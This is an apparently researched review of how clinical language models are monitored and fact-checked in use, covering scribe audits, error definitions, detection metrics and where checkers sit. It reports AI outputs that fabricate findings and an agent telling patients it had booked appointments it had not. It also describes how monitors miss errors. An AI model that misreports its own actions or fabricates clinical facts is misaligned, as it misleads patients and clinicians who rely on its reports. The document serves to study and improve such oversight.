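# Real-time monitoring and automated fact-checking of clinical language models in use

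## Clinical language models and the proposal for a separate checker

A clinical language model is a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next) used in patient care. Hospitals, clinics and companies use these models to write notes, summarise records, answer clinicians' questions and talk to patients. The text usually reads well, but some of it is wrong. Hospitals mostly rely on a clinician to read it and catch the mistakes. Specialists in medical-device regulation have proposed adding an oversight layer, a separate system that checks the model's outputs and can flag, block, revise or escalate them.

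### The main uses, with an error from each

An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. In one, a telephone call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. One scribe still wrote a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. Nobody had examined the rash, but a later reader would assume a clinician had seen it.

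Other products summarize the patient record, the electronic file of all notes, results and orders about one person. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested a similar task in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. They gave models published case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and had physicians mark up the answers. One answer misreported an "irregular pulse" among the patient's findings in the emergency department. An irregular pulse can point to a heart rhythm disorder, so one wrong adjective can change what the next doctor looks for.

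Clinicians can also ask a model questions about a patient's record. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a general practitioner uploads a patient's notes and chest X-ray and asks for possible diagnoses. The model suggests empyema, a collection of pus around the lung, and cites symptoms of pneumonia that do not appear in the notes.

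When patients use a chatbot directly, no clinician checks its answers before they read them. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, tested the "AI Doctor" in a blood-pressure app with an estimated five million or more downloads. A tester posing as a patient who had just taken a long-haul flight reported shortness of breath, anxiety, chest pain and nausea. The chatbot suggested jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise. Those symptoms fit a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and the two physicians who assessed the answer wrote that it should have told the user to seek help immediately.

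### Why a fluent draft can be wrong

A language model learns which words tend to follow others. Nothing in that process ties its sentences to facts about a particular patient, and it writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. Sarah Preum of Dartmouth, whose team analysed more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, told Patient Care Online that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one" (*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing*, 2026). Her team tested drafts from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

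The empyema case shows why medical expertise alone may not expose an error. As Onitiu and colleagues point out, the answer's description of pneumonia and empyema can be medically correct, but this patient doesn't have pneumonia. A specialist could miss the error without comparing the answer with the patient's notes. Content like this, which the source does not support, is called hallucination. An omission, where the text leaves out something important from the source, is even harder to spot by reading, since there is no wrong sentence to notice.

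### The clinician who reads and signs

The usual reassurance about clinical language models is that they only draft notes and replies, and that a clinician reads, corrects and signs each draft and so takes responsibility for it.

Human checking removes errors, but it takes time. *For the record*, a review of ambient voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after humans checked notes produced by speech recognition. It also reports that, in simulation, clinicians needed a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Hospitals buy these tools largely to save clinicians' time, so editing the drafts offsets some of the benefit.

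At a large New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the replies that a model drafted to their patients' messages, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). But a physician who edits a draft can still miss its errors, for example by shortening the reply and making its tone warmer while leaving in a dangerous sentence.

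Biro and colleagues tested error-catching directly in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages, every one with an AI-drafted reply. The physicians edited the replies as they saw fit and "sent" them in a simulation. Four of the 18 drafts contained a serious error:

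- a misspelt medicine name;
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a generic answer about stomach viruses to a parent whose child showed signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and the average participant missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Only one physician fixed all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35% to 45% of participants sent the faulty drafts unedited, and that five of the 20 caught the ketoacidosis. The kind of error made little difference. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) interprets the same data as showing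 that physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

In the survey afterwards, 90% of participants said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that participants missed errors because attention drops when most of what a reader checks is fine. If so, physicians in a real clinic may do worse than these 20, since errors in four drafts out of 18 is a fairly high rate and rarer errors would reduce attention further.

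The study was small, with 20 physicians and four errors, and no patients were at risk. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the results cannot show how many of the same mistakes they would have made writing from scratch. A physician who overlooks ketoacidosis in a draft might have overlooked it in the parent's message too. The study is decent evidence that a physician's signature does not guarantee a careful check, but it offers no evidence that a machine would catch more errors or that physicians would act on its warnings.

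### The 2023 proposal and its later use

The idea of a separate checker traces back to *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices*, a 2023 article in *Nature Medicine* by Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulatory science at TU Dresden, with Hugh Harvey, Tom Melvin and others. ChatGPT was then about half a year old, and search engines were about to build chatbots in. Most people look up their symptoms online before they see a doctor, and Gilbert and his colleagues worried that people would trust a conversational answer more than a list of links. Their underlying complaint, according to TU Dresden's *Dangerous chatbots*, is that chatbots make convincing statements that are verifiably wrong, that they have no model of medical "ground truth", and that users can't be certain of the quality of any response or the evidence behind it.

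The article also covered what a developer would have to do to get such a product approved. A notice for a talk on it, DiMe's *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), gives the main advice, which is to state a specific intended purpose, match the development process to the level of risk, constrain what users can ask and what the model can answer, and manage quality throughout. The separate checker belongs among these measures, and Onitiu and colleagues summarise it as a separate oversight layer that performs "automated real-time fact checking of model output". It responds to the complaint about ground truth by adding a component that has facts to consult, which the model lacks.

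The fact-checking layer was probably a minor part of the programme. When Gilbert reviewed the 2023 recommendations with Freyer and colleagues, the list covered intended purpose, guardrails on the output, benchmarks, clinical trials and a human who takes the final decision, but not the fact-checking layer.

Onitiu and colleagues use the idea for a different purpose, risk management under the EU's medical device rules, which require a manufacturer to define what a device is for, estimate the risks of that use, reduce them and then monitor what remains. They argue that language models break this sequence at the first step, because each new prompt can amount to a new use. Risk reduction fails as well. A manufacturer can train the imaginary lung tool on more cases of empyema, and its reasoning about empyema may improve slightly, but it can still attribute symptoms to a patient who never had them.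 Onitiu and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to "walk backward", starting with what the model can do and working out which uses, trade-offs and remaining risks follow. The oversight layer is meant for the remaining risks, which training cannot remove and someone has to control while the product is running.

That is a stronger reason for a checker than the original one because it does not depend on chatbots staying as poor as they were in 2023. Approval is no longer hypothetical either. *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* assesses a product that carries the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares conformity with EU rules. But Onitiu and colleagues give the checking layer only one sentence, leaving open what it should check against, how many errors it must catch and who deals with its alarms. The first question becomes harder when the idea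 is applied to products other than chatbots. Fact-checking a chatbot mostly means comparing its answers with medical knowledge, whereas a scribe's notes have to be compared with what the clinician and patient said.

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a checker of roughly this kind at Stanford, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. They reasoned that neither clinicians' review nor later manual audits can keep up with the volume or prevent harm in time. Their checker, a second language model, reads the patient's message, the drafted reply, some details from the record and up to five similar past messages with the replies that clinicians wrote. It first decides whether the draft contains an error, and if so assigns one or more of 59 error codes. The team designed it to run before a draft reaches anyone, but tested it on archived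 messages.

### Measuring a checker

Four measures recur wherever someone evaluates such a system. Suppose a checker reads 1,000 notes, of which 100 are faulty. The counts are invented.

| | Checker flags the note | Checker passes the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty notes | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound notes | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The **detection rate** is the share of faulty notes that the checker flags (60 of 100, or 60%). Many papers call it sensitivity or recall. The **false-alarm rate** is the share of sound notes that the checker flags (45 of 900, or 5%). **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct (60 of 105, or 57%).

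A detection rate means little on its own, since a checker that flags every note detects 100% of the faulty ones. Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common errors are. The checker in the earlier example detects 60% of faulty notes and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If only 20 of 1,000 notes are faulty, it flags 12 faulty notes and 49 sound ones. Its precision drops to 20%, so four out of five alarms are false, even though the checker is no worse than before.

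The fourth measure, the **AUC** (area under the curve), applies to checkers that give each output a suspicion score. It is the chance that a random faulty output scores higher than a random sound one, with ties counting half, and it doesn't depend on the score chosen to trigger an alarm. Suppose three faulty notes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two sound notes score 0.5 and 0.2. The faulty note scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give about 0.5. A hospital can't work out from the AUC alone how many alarms to expect.

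The Stanford checker's measured accuracy depends heavily on the unit of counting. Chen and colleagues compared the checker with one physician's labels on 100 messages across five broad domains of error, or 500 pairs of message and domain. The checker flagged 79 pairs, and the physician agreed with 47. It missed 26 that the physician had marked. Its detection rate was therefore 64%, its false-alarm rate 7.5% and its precision 59%, all per pair and not per message. When the checker had to name the exact error code, detection fell to 58% and precision to 44%.

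The choice of messages also affects these numbers. The team drew about equal numbers of flagged and unflagged messages, but the checker had flagged only about a fifth of the full set of 1,570. The sample therefore underrepresents messages the checker passed, including any with errors it missed. In ordinary traffic, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate would probably both be lower, with precision roughly unchanged.

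### Checking each output and watching the average

An oversight layer checks one output at a time, ideally before anyone signs or sends it. Hospitals can also monitor a system's average performance, for example by having clinicians audit a sample of notes every month. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue for organising this monitoring of average performance around a model's capabilities.

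Monitoring the whole system and checking individual notes cannot replace each other. A hospital may know that 10% of its notes are faulty without knowing whether a particular note is one of them. A checker that inspects every note can still miss a change in the system as a whole. If a software update introduces a type of error that the checker cannot detect, the number of flags stays flat while the notes get worse. The number can also mislead by rising when the checker changes or when clinicians start seeing a different mix of patients. To find out which of these has happened, someone has to read a sample of notes, including some that the checker passed.

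## What counts as an error, and how often deployed tools make one

The worked example of 1,000 notes started with a known set of 100 faulty ones. Nobody can compute a detection rate without such a set, and evaluators disagree about what belongs in it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, on a tool for African primary care, counts anything fabricated or clinically inaccurate as hallucination, and reports it in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). Some of those 50 responses wrongly flagged readings as abnormal, such as a blood oxygen level of 95% in Nairobi, which is normal at that altitude. The tool reported the number correctly but misinterpreted it, so a reviewer who only compared the output with the patient's notes might miss the error.

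Published hallucination rates for medical summaries run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, did not pool results, partly because studies defined hallucination differently. Some of the spread must come from real differences between tools. The August 2026 audit of three ambient scribes by Fox and colleagues also measured how much the counting method contributes.

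### The audit of three scribes

None of the 142 consultations involved a real patient. Fifty-seven were recorded UK primary care consultations between clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those it planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. One product wrote two notes per consultation, and two products were each missing one consultation, so there were 565 notes in all. The scribes had no patient record to draw on.

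Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each checked those candidates against the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute a candidate if that was at all defensible. GPT-5.4 decided the cases where they disagreed. This left 618 candidates, about one in ten of those reviewed.

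Those 618 findings were in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The searches often found the same mistake more than once, and Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. The share of notes with errors ranged from 21.3% for one product to 42.3% for another, but the products can't be ranked fairly because two processed replayed audio and the third received a transcript.

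The largest group of findings (111) concerns allergies and medicines. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A clinician who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another 93 findings are invented names and sexes. One patient whose name was inaudible was recorded as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. One product left out diagnoses that the clinician had stated aloud (53 findings), and two products turned phrases such as "yesterday" into calendar dates (44).

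A scribe with access to the patient record would usually have the patient's name and sex, and would have the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%. The actual rate for a scribe with that access could be lower or higher, because the record might also prevent other errors, or might fail to prevent some of these.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. A physician on the author team read 21 findings mixed with nine candidates that the models had rated important but refuted, without knowing which were which. The physician accepted 20 of the findings as genuine errors, but also accepted all nine refuted candidates. In a separate sample, an independent clinician accepted all 12 findings and all four refuted candidates. Between them they rejected one item out of 46. The audit can't show whether nearly everything they saw was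 a real error or whether clinicians tend to agree when shown a supposed error and asked whether it is one.

Other clinicians have agreed with each other much less. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were real. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. In a second study from Bergman's group, clinicians reading AI notes unaided found errors in 6.2% of them, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Clinicians may therefore confirm many errors they would not have found themselves, which fits the poor error-catching in the patient-message experiment.

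Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, and the team discloses that it builds evaluation tools commercially. Such a company benefits if buyers distrust the error rates that scribe vendors publish. But the team used no Composo product in the measurements, and it released its prompts, its verdicts and the transcript evidence for all 618 findings. A bigger limitation is that no clinician wrote notes on the same consultations, so the audit can't show whether scribes make more errors than people do. The paper cites one vendor's comparison, by Palm and colleagues, which reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

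### How the instruction changes the count

To test how much the result depended on the instruction to refute, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rejudge the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes. They kept the model, evidence and settings the same but changed the instruction. The model was now told to apply the standard of an informal reviewer about to sign the note, and to keep any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

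| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Refute if defensible | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Refute if defensible | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Refute if defensible | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of candidates that survived Claude Opus 5's review from 9.3% to 79.0%. The audit counts a note as faulty if at least one of its candidates survives, and the sampled notes had about 11 candidates each. With four-fifths of candidates surviving, 111 of the 115 notes (97%) count as faulty. Under the instruction to refute, the full panel's 134 surviving candidates were in only 32 of the same notes (28%).

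The figure of one note in three also depends partly on the choice of model. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 had the same instruction to refute candidate errors, but Claude rejected them more readily, and GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes.

Telling reviewers to refute candidate errors favours errors they can settle by looking at the text. Across the whole audit, 32.2% of candidate errors about doses and measured values survived, against 6.1% of candidate omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge what the note should have contained before calling something an omission. A model re-read 40 refuted omissions and classed ten as dismissed because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A clinician looking in the medication list for a medicine mentioned only in the history might still call it missing.

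This probably explains part of a large disagreement between published audits. Omissions make up 23.1% of the errors in Fox and colleagues' audit and between 54% and 86% in three earlier audits that used human reviewers. Using a language model to search for errors could also contribute, since language models are poor at noticing what a text leaves out. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues reported when physicians assessed their own AI-drafted notes.

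A checker's measured performance depends heavily on which list of errors it is scored against. All 134 of the panel's errors also counted as errors under the looser instruction, which added 889 more. A checker that flagged exactly those 1,023 candidates would detect every error on either list, but only 13% of its flags would be correct by the panel's list, compared with all of them by the longer one. A checker that flagged only the panel's 134 would detect 100% of the errors on the panel's list and 13% of those on the longer one, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure.

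A hospital that wants alarms only for serious errors might choose the short list, but that list would probably omit some errors the hospital's own clinicians consider dangerous. The two clinicians reviewed 13 of the candidates the panel had refuted and graded 11 as critical, meaning that the error would plausibly change care or safety. Thirteen is a small sample, though, and the models had already rated all of these candidates important.

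### Whether a reasonable inference is an error

The instruction to refute made an exception for "justified clinical inference", so the 31.3% leaves out inferences that the reviewing models found reasonable. A stricter reading of the notes would count them as errors. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much the error rate changes when such inferences are counted. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software.

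In one study, a language model wrote notes from 100 anonymised consultation transcripts, and an LLM judge broke each note into claims and compared them with the transcript. When the judge had to mark every claim that nobody had directly stated as a hallucination, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it could accept paraphrases, medical synonyms and inferences that a trained clinician would draw, the rate fell to 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

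Inference accounts for only part of that fall. With the looser instruction, the judge could also consult a medical knowledge base, and it checked every section of the extracted facts for support. The literal judge had made clear mistakes, such as rejecting "lisinopril" because the patient had called the drug by its brand name, Zestril. The paper lists ten disputed claims from one consultation, five of which are disputes only about vocabulary.

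The other five are harder. The patient has had burning stomach pain for three weeks and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers, stops the ibuprofen and starts a drug to protect the stomach. The doctor never states a diagnosis, but the note contains "Peptic ulcer disease".

Vachhani and colleagues would accept this inference because they think a clinical note should interpret a conversation as well as record it. The tests and the treatment suggest that the doctor suspected an ulcer, and without a working diagnosis the next reader has to guess why the patient is on a stomach drug. They also worry that developers who treat such inferences as errors will train models to stop making them, which could leave notes faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete. Accepting sound inferences also has a practical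 benefit, since a checker that objected to a third of all claims, many of them sound, would be very hard to use.

The opposing argument is that a note records what happened in one consultation and what that clinician concluded. A model can correctly predict what doctors usually think about such a patient and still be wrong about this doctor. The note lists peptic ulcer disease without "suspected" or "possible", before any test result. It also describes the patient as "Alert, in no acute distress". The judge's rules allow such stock phrases when the vital signs are normal, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The advice to consider a specialist referral comes from clinical guidelines, and the doctor never mentions it in the transcript.

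The same note also shows how easily a reasonable inference becomes an invented fact. It records a "15 pack-year" smoking history, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. Over fifteen years, that means a pack a day, and nobody had asked how much he smoked. The difference matters because doctors can use pack-years to decide who needs lung cancer screening.

Other definitions are stricter about inference. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, count a model's speculation about the cause of a condition as a hallucination if it lacks explicit support. Blaming the ulcer on ibuprofen would qualify. Fox and colleagues report that Australia's medical device regulator makes a similar distinction. Its device rules cover a scribe that generates a diagnosis the clinician did not state, but not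 one that only transcribes.

The looser judge's close match with the human annotators doesn't settle the dispute, because two reviewers can reach similar averages while flagging different claims. Annotators' finding a diagnosis medically reasonable also doesn't show that the doctor made it.

A checker probably shouldn't accept an inference just because it is reasonable. It should accept "lisinopril" in place of "Zestril", because they are the same drug whatever the doctor was thinking. But whether the doctor suspected an ulcer, noticed that the patient was alert or planned a referral is a fact about the consultation, and a plausible guess about it can be false. A scribe could still offer such guesses as suggestions for the clinician to confirm, but presenting them as the clinician's findings or decisions is much harder to defend.

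### Rates per sentence and per fact

Asgari and colleagues report rates that look far lower, with hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes (191 of 12,999) and omission of 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, mostly using a 2023 version of GPT-4 on mock primary care consultations. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

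The 1.47% hallucination rate is low largely because it is measured per sentence, and the notes averaged 29 sentences. If each of the 191 faulty sentences had been in a different note, 42% of the 450 notes would have contained a hallucination. If they had been scattered at random, the share would have been about 35%. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably lower, but it could still be large. Fox and colleagues used consultations from the same public collection and found at least one verified failure in 43.4% of notes, though they also counted omissions.

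The hallucination and omission percentages also have different denominators, so comparing them obscures how common omissions were. The doctors marked 1,712 transcript sentences as omitted, nine times the number of hallucinated sentences. They judged 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions to be major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management if nobody corrected it. There were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

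Both percentages combine successive attempts to improve a system, including the failed ones, so neither is the error rate of a product that a hospital can buy. One experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. One of the best experiments produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. The team had been adjusting its prompts on the same kind of mock consultation, so that result may not carry over to new patients. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and their baseline prompts came from the company's own product.

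According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a 2026 medRxiv preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluates Epic's IP Insights, a tool hospitals were already using to summarise patients' notes inside the patient record. The study covers a seven-hospital system, apparently Mount Sinai in New York. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* identifies Girish Nadkarni, one of the preprint's authors, as the head of an institute there.

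The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into small factual statements and checked them for hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 statements. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 statements in the remaining 671 summaries, or about seven per summary.

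That 11.79% is the detector's flag rate, and physicians did not confirm each flag. The agreement figure is less reassuring than it seems because it implies nine disagreements in 295 statements, which is a lot if only about 35 of those statements (12%) were hallucinated. Five summaries are also too few to represent the patients of seven hospitals. The study is good evidence that unsupported statements are a regular problem in this tool, but the true rate could be several points higher or lower.

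The summaries drew on an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes. This may be partly deliberate, since Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes Inpatient Insights, apparently the same tool, as analysing recent patient data and highlighting important updates. A hallucination rate doesn't measure whether the other notes contained something the clinician needed.

The researchers also had the tool regenerate summaries and compared 385 pairs. The two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of pairs. A clinician who checks one summary and then regenerates it may get different content and different errors.

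## Where the checker sits and what it can do to an output

*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a language model tool that runs inside the patient record at Stanford's medical centre. A physician in a cardiology department asked the tool for a one-paragraph description of a patient, with the day's relevant data and the plan. The answer left out the patient's pacemaker, his earlier stents and the reason for his admission, cardiogenic shock (the heart could not pump enough blood). The physician clicked a thumbs-down icon.

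An oversight layer could have acted on that request at four points. A later check can read more but is less likely to prevent harm.

| When the check runs | What it can read | What it can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model answers | The question, who is asking, the patient record | Abstain, send a fixed reply, ask for more information, order extra checks | Useful answers withheld |
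| After the answer, before anyone reads it | The above and the complete answer | Release, rewrite, block, escalate to a person | The reader waits |
| While a clinician reviews the draft | The above and the clinician's edits | Flag a passage, show the evidence, ask for confirmation | The clinician's attention |
| After someone files or sends the text | The final text and anything recorded since | Alert someone, correct the text, contact the patient | Someone may already have acted on the error |

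A checker could only have estimated the risk of this request before the model wrote its paragraph, but afterwards it could have compared the paragraph with the patient's record. VeriFact, another Stanford system, checks individual statements against the record, but checking the statements in an answer doesn't reveal that the answer left out a pacemaker.

### Before the model answers

Unell and colleagues built a predictor that runs at the earliest point, before the model writes an answer, and estimates the chance that a user will reject that answer.

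The tool logged 74,729 interactions between September 2025 and April 2026. Users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 1,196 of them (1.6%). The team dropped follow-up questions, incomplete entries and its own test queries. That left 878 rated answers, and users had rejected a third of them.

The predictor is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs its inputs and adds them up into a probability. The team tried every combination of five inputs and kept four:

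- the question, converted into numbers that represent its meaning;
- the user's job, such as physician or registered nurse;
- the user's department;
- which of two OpenAI models would write the answer.

The length of the patient's record was not among the inputs selected for the predictor. The team trained the predictor on eight weeks of feedback, chose its settings on the next four weeks and tested it on the following 19, retraining it each week as new feedback arrived. Its AUC in the test period was 0.719 (95% confidence interval 0.670 to 0.767), where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

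The wording of the question added almost nothing to the predictor's performance. The AUC was 0.715 without the wording and 0.618 with the wording alone, so the predictor mostly learned which users reject answers and which model's answers they reject. Users rejected 47% of the rated answers from GPT-4o mini and 26% of those from GPT-4.1 mini. The two models may have received different questions, but a hospital that sees such a gap should probably consider dropping the weaker model before building a tool to predict its failures.

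Unell and colleagues propose two uses, each with its own threshold. The high threshold is for abstaining, where the system declines to answer. In the test period it flagged 25 of 427 answers, and users had rejected 22 of those, a precision of 88%, but it caught only 13% of all rejections. The low threshold is for triggering further checks, such as a hallucination detector. It caught 167 of the 168 rejections but flagged 415 of the 427 answers, so it would save a hospital only 12 checks compared with checking every answer. A threshold in between flagged 263 answers and caught 82% of the rejections. The team calculated these results afterwards from the logs, and no user had an answer withheld.

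The predictor needs so little computation that it runs on a single ordinary processor without a graphics chip. When the system abstains, it also saves the computation of generating an answer.

### Rejection is not the same as error

A thumbs-down records that a user was dissatisfied, but the answer may have been correct and either too long or useless for that person's job. A thumbs-up is also weak evidence of accuracy, since the primary care physicians in the patient-message experiment missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

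In Stanford's cardiology department, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians expect more specific detail and that a high-level summary is often enough for a nurse practitioner's work. They may well be right, but the ratings would look the same if the nurse practitioners were overlooking errors that the physicians noticed.

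The difference matters if a hospital uses the predictor to decide which answers get a fact-check. The predictor rates nurse practitioners' questions as low risk. If those users are missing errors, it will direct checks away from the people who most need them. A hospital could find out by having clinicians look for errors in a sample of accepted answers. Until someone does that, the predictor is a poor guide to where the tool is wrong, though it predicts reasonably well where users will be dissatisfied.

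The 1.6% who gave feedback also differ from other users. Residents used the tool often but rarely rated it, while registered nurses were much more likely to rate it. If users who gave no feedback are happier with their answers, rejections would be rarer in ordinary traffic than in the test, and precision would be lower at both thresholds.

### Between the answer and its first reader

Once the answer exists, a checker can read it and stop it. Chen and colleagues designed their Stanford checker for this point.

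The acceptable delay depends on who is waiting. A system can draft a reply to a patient's message long before a clinician opens the inbox, so the clinician may not notice a check that takes a minute. A clinician who has just typed a question will notice a ten-second wait. On the telephone, a pause of more than about a second starts to feel unnatural.

The checker's action matters as much as the delay it adds. Blocking a sound answer deprives the user of it, whereas an unnecessary warning takes only a moment to read. Unell and colleagues therefore accept far more false alarms when an alarm triggers extra checks than when it makes the system abstain. If a language model rewrites the answer, the new text can contain new errors, so a careful system has to check it again while the reader waits.

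### During review and after filing

A checker that runs during review can leave doubtful cases to the clinician by marking a sentence and showing the passage in the record that seems to contradict it. In the invented example of 1,000 notes, the checker raised 105 flags, which would add an hour and three-quarters at one minute each. Editing 1,000 drafts takes 75 hours at the 4.5 minutes per draft measured in simulation, so the flags may add relatively little time. The greater risk is probably that clinicians come to treat a draft without flags as verified and read it less carefully.

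Asking for confirmation is a stronger action than flagging. Hippocratic AI, which sells AI agents for telephone calls with patients, uses confirmation when an agent fills in a form during a call. The agent repeats important details, such as medicine names and dates, to the patient and stores only what the patient confirms, according to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company's own staff.

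The same system checks the form again after the call, when it can read the whole transcript. It can then find answers that the patient gave before the question came up or corrected later in the call. In company-run evaluations covering two periods of late 2025, human reviewers rechecked every form field in a random 2.5% of calls. They corrected 0.117% of fields in one period and 0.17% in the other.

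In 60% of the calls with a form error, the cause was speech recognition or the surrounding software, not the model misreading the transcript. This is a problem for any checker that treats the transcript as correct. If the speech recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" and the note repeats "fifty", the note matches the transcript and the checker passes the error.

Appointment booking shows how an immediate check and a later one can work together. Hippocratic AI's agent sometimes told patients that it had booked an appointment when it had not, which happened in 0.49% of cases in the company's audit of thousands of scheduling interactions. A checker that queries the booking system during the call reduced the figure to 0.13%, catching about three-quarters of the false confirmations. Another checker found the rest within minutes of the call, so staff could ring the patient back.

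This arrangement suits appointments unusually well. The booking system shows definitively whether an appointment exists, and a patient who is misinformed about next Tuesday's appointment for ten minutes comes to no harm. The arrangement is less safe for insulin doses, because a patient who hears the wrong dose may inject it before anyone calls back.

### Patient-facing chat: CareGuardAI

When no clinician reviews the chatbot's answers before the patient sees them, a flag is useful only if it triggers an action automatically. The checker has to block, replace or rewrite the answer, or bring in a person.

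*Beyond Agreeable Chatbots*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that training a model to be safe isn't enough because patients leave out important facts and models tend to go along with them. It proposes CareGuardAI, a system that supervises a chatbot at inference time, meaning while it is producing an answer. Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, describe the design in detail:

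1. A small language model, the controller, sorts the patient's question into one of six risk categories. It looks for signs of vulnerability such as pregnancy, and can ask the patient multiple-choice questions about age, symptoms or urgency.
2. Fixed rules turn the result into instructions, such as "do not prescribe".
3. GPT-4o mini writes an answer under those instructions.
4. Two copies of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, score the answer from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and one for hallucination.
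5. The system releases the answer if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it sends the criticism back for a rewrite, up to three times, and then blocks the answer and advises the patient to see a professional.

The whole process averaged 13.8 seconds per question on one high-end graphics chip. Nasarian and colleagues don't report how long GPT-4o mini took without the checks, so the added delay is unknown. A patient typing into an app might accept a 13.8-second wait, but someone on a phone call would not.

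CareGuardAI uses the same evaluators to release answers and to score them, so every released answer counts as a success. On three sets of test questions, between 98.7% and 99.8% of its answers met both limits, compared with between 60% and 86.7% for GPT-4o mini alone. The comparison is much less impressive than it looks, because CareGuardAI's success rate and block rate add up to 100% on each set, and its success rate therefore measures only how seldom it blocks an answer.

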